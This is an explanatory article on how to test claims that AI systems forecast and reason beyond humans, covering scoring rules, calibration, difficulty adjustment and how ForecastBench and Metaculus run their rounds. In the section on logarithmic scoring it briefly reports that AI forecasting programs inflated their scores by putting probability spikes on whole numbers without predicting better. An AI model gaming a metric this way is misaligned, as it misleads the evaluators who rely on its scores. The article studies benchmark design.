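# Testing claims that AI systems forecast and reason beyond human ability

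## What "beyond human reasoning" means as a testable claim

Claims that an artificial intelligence (AI) system reasons beyond human ability mostly concern forecasting and solving open problems. Forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events, such as an election result or a change in interest rates. The open problems are mainly in mathematics, and people have tried to solve them without success. Evaluating these claims became pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to solve important open problems in mathematics. That year the Forecasting Research Institute also announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the best human forecasters on its test.

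### Questions, models and harnesses

A forecasting question asks about something that will later become a matter of record, and it must be precise because someone will have to decide what the answer was. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, considers whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed. Because "succeed" was too vague to forecast, the author asked for the probability that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. That could still mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one, and a human forecaster he consulted answered 5 to 10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording. Careful question writers therefore set down in advance the criteria and the date that will settle the matter. The question resolves when the outcome is known and someone records it under those criteria.

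Superforecasters are people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In 2015, Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not about as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

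Most of these AI systems are built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and produce new text in response to a request. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date after which the model supposedly saw no training data. To test whether a model can predict an event rather than recall it, a tester needs an event that happened after that date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against relying too heavily on the cutoff. Developers publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and it may cover only the main phase of training. Data from a later phase can contain some information about events after the cutoff.

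Forecasting companies run the model inside a program, called a harness or scaffold, that searches for information, divides up the work, runs the model repeatedly and combines the answers. The Astral Codex Ten author put his question about colds to FutureSearch's harness, which launched three subordinate agents and read 16 websites in the first two minutes. After five minutes and $8, it returned a probability of 7% with 212 sources. The harness of another company, Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to analyse their reasoning and produce one number. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimates that a good harness helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

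### Three claims under one name

A system may be more accurate than the best humans on questions that humans also answer. Paleka and colleagues describe the gold standard for testing this, which is to give the forecaster unresolved questions, wait until they resolve, and then score the predictions. In 2024 FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* offered a definition that such a test could use. It defines a superhuman forecaster as one that consistently outperforms the crowd forecast on a large enough number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform. The crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of the platform's users, is hard to beat. One reader objected that the bar was unfairly high because the crowd already performs at a superhuman level. FutureSearch replied that a few enthusiastic people perform at roughly that level, and that the papers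 it criticized had themselves claimed to match or beat the crowd. Both sides have a point, and the choice of comparison matters because a system can outperform every individual expert and still be less accurate than the average of their forecasts.

A different claim is that a system has solved a problem no human had solved, in a form that humans can check. The standard example is a proof of an open conjecture. One proof is enough evidence, without a sample of conjectures or a panel of human competitors, because the human baseline is the history of failed attempts. How the system found the proof doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but it does affect how much credit the system deserves. A mathematician may have supplied the key idea, or the system may have failed on hundreds of other problems first.

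Some answers cannot be checked directly by any human. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with chess. Anyone can see that a program wins its games, but when it prefers one move to another in a position that it evaluates better than any human could, no human can establish whether that preference was right. Such answers can only be tested indirectly, for example by checking whether they are consistent with the model's other answers. These tests can expose errors but cannot confirm that an answer is right. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that, ahead of the 2026 football World Cup, put Argentina's chance of winning at 50%. The same model should put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, though nobody can tell which.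 If it answers 80%, the two numbers are consistent but may both be badly off.

Which of these claims applies depends as much on the question as on the system. The forecast about colds can only be tested indirectly until 2040, when it can be checked against the outcome. Other questions can never be tested directly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* considers what would happen to the American economy if the Democrats won an election. If they do win, we can observe whether the economy is bad a year later, but not whether their victory made it worse, because we can't observe the same year under the other party.

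People conflate these claims partly because success in one makes success in another easier to believe. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes an example in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He had suspected that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Their solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind. Those solutions are a fair reason to drop his objection, but no number of them could show how accurate the systems' forecasts are.

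### Solving and checking

For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it, so people can test a claimed solution to an open problem even if they could never have found it themselves, whether it came from a person or an AI. For example, 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone looking for them by trying the prime numbers in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times before reaching 83, which works because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication. The gap is much larger for larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can check the pair in a split second, but recovering it from the product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

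Some answers are harder to check than others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei puts sudoku puzzles on the easy side and the addition of two 900-digit numbers in the middle, because checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. A novel diet is at the hard end. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that benefits a general population would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when an examiner has an answer key. Resolution criteria similarly make a forecast easier to check by tying the outcome to something a person can look up.

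The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as one category, and a comment there singles out tasks that are merely expensive to check. A question about a diet's effects is one of these, because a long enough trial would answer it. But a single event can't establish whether 70% was the right probability, however much is spent on checking.

Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a government will fall by December. Neither outcome would show whether 70% was right. The forecast allowed a 30% chance that the government would survive, and if it fell, forecasts of 60% or 90% would have fitted just as well. A single outcome can flatly contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a forecaster who gives 95% to each of many events should be wrong about 5% of them.

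A large number of forecasts can help show which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70% chance and another gives each 60%. If 70% is right, about 70 of the events will happen, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or roughly 4.6. The second forecaster's expected total of 60 is a little over two standard deviations lower, which is about where statisticians begin to take a gap seriously. With only ten events, the expected number is seven and the standard deviation about 1.4, so six would not be surprising. This calculation assumes that the events are unrelated. Paleka and colleagues note that many questions about a given year can depend on one event, such as a presidential election, and a forecaster who guesses that event correctly will look good on all of them.

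### What a complete claim must state

It follows that a claim of superior accuracy is always a claim about a set of questions and a comparison. To be testable it must state:

1. the system, with the version of the model and its harness;
2. the class of problems, and how the testers chose them;
3. the human baseline, meaning who the people were and how they worked;
4. the information and the time that each side had;
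5. the size of the difference, and the uncertainty around it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a longer checklist of the same kind, written in consultation with 23 experts, for AI companies that report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the exact model version, the techniques testers used to draw out its performance, the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty, how testers recruited the human sample, and any differences between the human and machine tests. It also covers what finding would count against the report's conclusions and whether the company registered this beforehand. A forecasting report also needs the date on which each side answered, because a forecast made a week later can draw on another week of news.

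If the claim is that an AI system solved an open problem, evidence that the problem was open serves as the baseline, and there is no margin to estimate if the proof is valid. If nobody can check the answers, whoever makes the claim has to name the indirect test and the errors it could have caught.

Now take an invented headline: "AI beats the experts at prediction." Almost every word in it needs replacing.

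"AI" might mean a model that anyone can use, or the same model inside a costly harness. It might mean the best of fifty systems, whose top score will be partly luck; Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse. It might also mean a system whose raw forecasts were worse than the human crowd's. FutureSearch criticised a 2024 paper whose system beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its forecasts, and asked whether the crowd would still have lost if its forecasts had been adjusted in the same way.

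Some predictions are much easier than others. As Astral Codex Ten remarks, a forecaster who is right 85% of the time has achieved nothing if the questions resemble whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The kinds of questions also vary by source. According to Paleka and colleagues, the prediction market Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sports, while the platform Manifold includes many personal questions, such as whether the asker will go to the gym that day.

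"The experts" is the phrase most likely to mislead. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined language-understanding tests on which systems had supposedly overtaken humans. On one test, the human score came from 100 items, 3% of the set the systems had to answer. On another, the humans were online workers paid about $3.60 an hour. Forecasting comparisons have a similar problem. Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters behind the 2026 parity announcement made their forecasts in 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the matter, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats. The experts' forecasts may not be purely human either, since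 professional forecasters now use language models too, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

The headline doesn't show what information the humans and the system had. FutureSearch found a paper that compared human forecasts from 15 April 2024 with a system's forecasts from an unspecified later date. Paleka and colleagues worry that a system may match human forecasts by copying them if it can find them in its training data or by searching.

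A test of whether an AI "beats" human forecasters needs enough questions to detect a difference between them. FutureSearch objected to a study by Schoenegger and colleagues that declared a group of language models equivalent to a human crowd based on 31 questions. The study's margin for equivalence was so wide that a forecaster who answered 50% to everything would also have passed. Finding no difference is weak evidence of parity when the test was unlikely to detect one. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance in the events leaves little room for improvement. Astral Codex Ten quotes their argument, and its *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* doubts the prediction but treats it as a real possibility. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, even a perfect forecaster would beat trained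 humans by only a small margin, and a test would need a great many questions to detect it.

A complete version of the headline, with equally invented figures, might read as follows. In March, an outside body drew 600 yes-or-no questions on politics and economics at random, all of which resolved by the end of June. Version 3 of a named model answered them in a named harness that averages ten runs. Thirty superforecasters, in teams of five, answered the same questions on the same days. Both sides had one hour per question and could search the web, but neither could see market prices or other people's forecasts. The system's average error was 4% lower than that of the teams' combined forecast, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of differences consistent with the data) from 1% to 7%.

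Such a claim can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. An organiser who records outcomes carelessly can still fill in every entry on the list. The claim also assumes there is a sensible way to compute the "error" of a probability when the event either happened or did not.

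## How probability forecasts are scored

An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, which puts it on the same scale as a probability. A forecast of 70% is then 0.3 away from the outcome if the event happens and 0.7 away if it doesn't. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and the average over many questions measures the forecaster's accuracy.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

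The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who is always certain and always right averages 0, one who is always certain and always wrong averages 1, and one who answers 50% to everything averages 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind the 2026 parity announcement, uses this score.

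The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. The two rules differ most when a confident forecast turns out wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity, which no number of later successes can offset, so Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

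The logarithmic score also works for questions with numerical answers. The forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible values, and the score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the true value. This score can be inflated when the answer must be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft that Airbus delivers in a month. In its analysis of a spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting programs, Metaculus describes programs that put tall spikes on the whole numbers and nothing in between. The spikes raised the programs' scores without better predicting which whole number was correct, and people drawing curves on a screen could not easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format with a fixed list of possible answers.

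### Why an honest forecast scores best

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they put on what happened doesn't do this. In an example from Metaculus, someone who honestly gives a six on a fair die a 17% chance would average 0.72 under that rule, while someone who claims 5% would average 0.80. Forecasters could therefore improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe.

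The Brier score is proper, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected score. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises the expected score to 0.25.

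The logarithmic score is proper too. Metaculus illustrates this with its Baseline score, which rescales the logarithmic score so that a 50% forecast earns 0 and complete certainty in the correct outcome earns 100. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance expects 28 points for forecasting 80%, 24 for 70%, 21 for 90% and −34 for 99%.

Some familiar measures don't reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. One is the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p). This is linear in q, so reporting either 0% or 100% always gives the lowest expected error. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, doesn't reward honesty either, because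 it treats 51% and 99% alike. Paleka and colleagues would use it only as a sanity check.

Properness also depends on how the organisers run the test. Paleka and colleagues show that if organisers record a constant share of outcomes wrongly, a forecaster can improve the logarithmic score by pulling extreme probabilities towards the middle. In one set of automatically resolved questions they cite, 1 to 5% of the recorded outcomes were wrong. A prize for first place also distorts the incentive, because a gamble can raise a forecaster's chance of winning while worsening the expected score.

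Timing can also create an incentive to misreport. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes early, but it can resolve No only at the end. If scores were averaged only until resolution, a forecaster could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at the start, when only a Yes was possible, and lowering the number later. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the whole planned period and counts the days after an early resolution as zeros, so people who were right sometimes receive a surprisingly small score.

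### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score requires two abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that splits the Brier score accordingly:

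Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

The calculation groups the questions by the forecast they received. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened, with groups weighted by size. Discrimination is the average squared gap, weighted the same way, between that share and the base rate b, which is the share of events that happened across all the questions. The last term is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions.

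Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster. Forecaster A says 30% every time, so all the questions form one group. 30% of the events in that group happened, which matches the forecast, so the calibration error is zero. That share also equals the base rate, so the discrimination is zero too, and A's Brier score is 0.21.

Forecaster B says 80% on 30 of the questions, and 24 of those events happen. On the other 70, B says 8.6%, and six happen. Since 24/30 is 80% and 6/70 is 8.6%, B is also perfectly calibrated. But B's groups lie far from the base rate, and the discrimination is

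0.3 × (0.80 − 0.30)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.30)² ≈ 0.075 + 0.032 = 0.107.

B's Brier score is therefore about 0.21 − 0.107 = 0.103, half of A's. A needed to know only how often such events happen and could not tell which ones to expect, so calibration alone cannot show that a forecaster is superior.

Calibration can favour the worse forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so this observer looks poorly calibrated. The informed forecast still gets the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

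The decomposition has a weakness when the questions cover many subjects. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) points out that such formulas generally suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. In a mixed tournament, the base rate depends partly on wording. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and 5% of them happen, the discrimination is zero. If half of the questions are reworded to ask whether the event will *not* happen, the same forecaster says 95% to those, the base rate becomes 50%, and the discrimination rises to about 0.20, though the forecaster knows no more than before. The Brier score is 0.0475 in both cases. A tester comparing two forecasters' discrimination should therefore use the same questions in the same wording.

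### Measuring calibration

Forecasters use many probabilities, so testers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. A reliability diagram plots, for each bin, the share of events that happened against the average forecast. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average distance between forecast and frequency across the bins, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it.

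Forecaster C sorts the 100 questions into the same two groups as B but says 99% where B said 80%, and 0.1% where B said 8.6%. C's high forecast is plotted 19 percentage points below the diagonal and its low forecast 8.5 points above it, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. The expected calibration error is 0.3 × 19 + 0.7 × 8.5, or about 11.6 points.

Expected calibration error is unreliable when bins are small. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 100 unrelated questions, ten each at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. In each group of ten, chance will usually push the number of events above or below its expected value, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. On average, this forecaster would show an error of about 10 points. With 1,000 questions in each bin, the figure would fall to about one point. C's error of 11.6 points comes from bins of 30 and 70 questions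 with nearly certain forecasts, where chance is very unlikely to have produced it. The same error spread over ten bins of ten would be close to what chance alone produces.

Wider bins hold more questions but can hide errors. Suppose a bin runs from 50 to 100%. Half of its forecasts are 60%, for events that happen 80% of the time, and half are 90%, for events that happen 70% of the time. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 75%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. A reported calibration error therefore means little unless the tester also states the bins and the number of forecasts in each.

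### When the two scores disagree

The three invented forecasters also show that two proper scores can rank the same people differently.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error (Murphy) | Discrimination | Brier score (lower is better) | Average logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| B | 80% on 30, 8.6% on 70 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.103 | −0.355 |
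| C | 99% on 30, 0.1% on 70 | 0.016 | 0.107 | 0.119 | −0.694 |

By the Brier score, C is far better than A and close to B. By the logarithmic score, C is the worst, and slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Almost all of C's loss comes from 12 confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for each mistake is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty is 6.9 for each of the six events that C put at 0.1%.

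Both rankings are valid because forecasts have different uses. Someone who only wants to know which events to prepare for could rely on C, who separates likely from unlikely events exactly as well as B does. But an insurer who relied on C's probability of 0.1% would charge $1 for each policy paying $1,000, so the 70 policies would bring in $70 and cost $6,000. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, because each gives different weight to different errors. A claim of superiority is stronger if it holds under more than one score, particularly when the system often gives extreme probabilities.

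### Allowing for difficult questions

The average Brier score also depends on how difficult the questions are. A forecaster who knows only the correct base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events as uncertain as a coin toss and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. People who choose their own questions can therefore look skilled by choosing easy ones. *An IRT forecasting model* raises this problem for average Brier scores in general. It addresses the problem with a method from educational testing theory that estimates forecasters' expertise and events' difficulty together.

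Even when everyone answers the same questions, the mix of difficulties affects how much each skill counts toward the score. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. A forecaster who gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score of about 0.10. Perfect foresight about the rare events helps less because forecasting 5% for each already leaves little error to remove.

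The oldest correction for difficulty is a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast. The Brier skill score is 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score). B's skill relative to A is 1 − 0.103/0.210, or 51%. The result depends heavily on the reference. A has no skill compared with the base rate, but 16% compared with a forecaster who always says 50%. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published paper from a developer of forecasting systems, cites earlier findings that this ratio is biased and fragile in small samples, and subtracts one score from the other instead.

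Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give an event 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their logarithmic scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92, and their Peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's logarithmic score, so the effect of its difficulty mostly cancels out. But a Peer score depends on who the other forecasters are. Metaculus's crowd forecast averages 14.8 against the site's human users, so a program with the same score against other programs is not necessarily as accurate as the crowd.

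Metaculus uses a head-to-head score to compare a team of forecasting programs with a team of its selected Pro Forecasters. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(p_bot / p_pro), where p_bot is the programs' probability and p_pro is the Pros' probability. If the programs forecast 60% and the Pros forecast 75%, the programs score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of No, and the programs score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47. If the true probability is 75%, the programs' expected score is 0.75 × (−22.3) + 0.25 × 47.0, or about −5 points per question. An error of 15 percentage points on every question would therefore lower the average score by only about 5 points, while chance moves the score on a single question by far more. In spring 2026 the programs averaged −1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to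 2.37. That interval is too wide to rule out a small but real advantage for either side.

### ForecastBench's adjustment

Peer and head-to-head scores only work when forecasters have answered the same questions. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered one set in July 2024, and new models have been answering other sets since. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the difficulty-adjusted Brier score that the benchmark adopted in 2025 to handle this. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on that question.

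The benchmark has two kinds of question and estimates their difficulty differently. For market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own price. The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus this difficulty, so a negative number means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the market price implied a 40% chance of an event, a forecaster said 50%, and the event happened. The market price's score is 0.36 and the forecaster's is 0.25, so the adjusted score is −0.11. Now suppose that on an easier question the market price implied 95%, a forecaster said 90%, and the event happened. The forecaster's raw score is good, at 0.01, but the adjusted score is slightly positive, at 0.0075, because the market price's score is 0.0025.

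Dataset questions, which the benchmark generates from regularly updated data series, have no market price. For these, the benchmark fits a "two-way fixed effects" model, which treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the forecaster, an effect of the question and noise. This model can compare forecasters who share no questions. Suppose X averages 0.10 on an early set where Y averages 0.15, and Z averages 0.20 on a later set where Y averages 0.25. X and Z are each 0.05 better than Y, so the model rates them equal, although Z's raw score is twice X's. This comparison assumes that Y's ability stayed the same. If Y has become worse, perhaps because its training data have aged, Z looks better than it should. Bastani and colleagues warn that GPT-4.5, then the best model on their leaderboard, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only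 through other models.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the difficulty adjustment in a simulation, where the true order of the forecasters was known. It judged each score by the Spearman correlation between the true order and the order the score produced, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). The difficulty-adjusted score reached 0.91, against 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Some of the simulated sets contained questions whose difficulty for the market differed unusually widely from their difficulty for the forecasters, and the method should perform worse on these. The gap between 0.91 and 0.64 is a strong reason not to use plain Brier scores when forecasters answer different questions. How well the 0.91 applies to real forecasters depends on how closely the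 simulated ones resemble them.

The adjustment assumes that a question that is harder for the market is harder for everyone by the same amount. In 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. Subtracting the full unit therefore makes forecasters who happen to receive hard questions look better than they are. The superforecasters don't seem to have benefited from this, since correcting for their mix of questions slightly improved their adjusted score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

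When all the forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score doesn't change their ranking, because every score shifts by the same amount. Vaticinus Research confirmed this in 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. It also split the questions at random into halves and found that the Brier rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.87.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its results as a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, and certainty in the wrong answer every time scores 0. Forecaster A above would score 54 and B would score 68. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and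 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

ForecastBench adds a constant to the adjusted score before taking the square root, because the adjusted score is often negative. In August 2026, the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions was −0.0173 and the constant was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596 and its square root is 0.244, so the index is 100 × (1 − 0.244) = 75.6. The constant is the average difficulty of the market questions, so the published index can change even when a forecaster's answers and adjusted score stay the same.

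Kučinskas and colleagues originally described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after two readers objected. On a single question, the index takes the square root of a squared distance, which leaves the plain distance and rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty. The problem shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent events that each have a 70% chance, the forecast that maximises the expected index is already very close to 70%, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions. The problem also doesn't affect the order of the leaderboard, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first and converts only the average.

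## Question sets about events that have not happened

Developers try to test a model on material they kept out of its training, because a model can repeat answers it was trained on. This exclusion is hard to guarantee when the training data includes much of the internet. Questions about events that have not happened avoid this problem, because no training data can contain their outcomes.

Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench because earlier tests used questions that had already resolved. "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" could test a model whose training data ended before the end of that year, but not later models. A fixed set of questions therefore goes out of date as developers release new models, and developers can also tune their systems to it. A live test keeps replacing the questions with new ones whose outcomes are not yet known, but developers can still learn what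 kinds of question to expect.

### How ForecastBench runs a round

Every night, ForecastBench's software collects questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five supply data: ACLED (which tracks conflict and protests), the statistical databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. The software favours heavily traded market questions, which tend to be higher quality, and a language model filters out poor ones. In 2024 this left a bank of 2,060 market questions and 4,375 dataset questions.

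Every two weeks the benchmark draws 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Bastani and colleagues give examples from September 2025. One market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. One dataset question asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later, and another whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their average over the previous year. The riot question comes from a template that can be reused for other countries. Forecasters give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, each for a different date between seven days and ten years ahead.

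The timetable below comes from Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| −10 | The software draws the questions |
| 0, at 00:00 UTC | The institute publishes the question set |
| 0, at 23:59:59 UTC | Forecasts are due |
| 1 | The institute publishes the forecasts |
| 14 | Scoring begins |
| 50 | New systems join the tournament leaderboard |

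The ten days before publication leave time to survey human forecasters in rounds that include them. AI teams get only one day, which is too short for people to answer the whole set by hand. Both sides' forecasts are due on the same date, so neither can use later news.

When the software draws a question, it also records a freeze value, which is the market price for a market question and a relevant current figure for a dataset question. If the question is whether a chess player's rating will rise, for example, the freeze value is the player's current rating. Systems on the tournament leaderboard receive the freeze value with each question, so they start from a figure about ten days old.

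Once the forecasts are in, the software checks the sources every night. It resolves each dataset question from the latest available data when its date arrives, and each market question from the outcome the platform records. Under the 2024 rules, market questions also received provisional scores while still open, based on the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. If the crowd forecast was 40% and a system had forecast 60%, the provisional score was (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Crowd forecasts tend to become more accurate as the date approaches, but until then a system that disagreed with the crowd for good reasons got a worse provisional score than one that agreed.

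A system could also gain by skipping difficult questions, so the benchmark supplies a forecast for each one skipped. The 2024 rules replaced a missing market forecast with the crowd's forecast on the due date and a missing dataset forecast with 50%. Karger and colleagues conceded that the market rule might seem too generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain by copying prices from the markets' websites. By August 2026, according to Dominus, a system had to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and every missing forecast counted as 50%.

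The tournament leaderboard, the source of the 2026 parity announcement, allows any method, including search, extra training and combinations of models. A separate baseline leaderboard, which the institute told Dominus it plans to retire, tests models without tools or market prices. The overall score weights the market average and the dataset average equally. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset results, so each of their market results counts about nine times as much as a dataset result.

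New systems wait 50 days because early rankings are unstable. Dominus reports that in the institute's own analysis, market rankings had largely settled by then, but only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stayed there. A preliminary leaderboard leaves out market questions and gives results sooner, usually after about ten days, when at least 225 dataset questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters on this board in March 2026, only one of which still did by mid-April. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the early results robust, but leads this narrow can evidently disappear within weeks.

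### How FutureEval separates the model from the harness

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a benchmark built around tournaments for forecasting bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. Bots had 24 hours to answer in 2024, according to *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024). The shorter window reduces the chance that one bot sees news that another missed, and it gives a bot's maker little time to intervene. Unlike ForecastBench, the tournament also includes numerical and multiple-choice questions. One question was about the average price of gasoline in the United States in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon.

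Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* forbids human involvement in the forecasts. Each bot must post its reasoning with every forecast, and its maker must let Metaculus inspect the code. Metaculus explained that under the 2024 rules, a bot could use any public forecast, including those on Metaculus, but its maker's view of a question could not influence the bot's answer.

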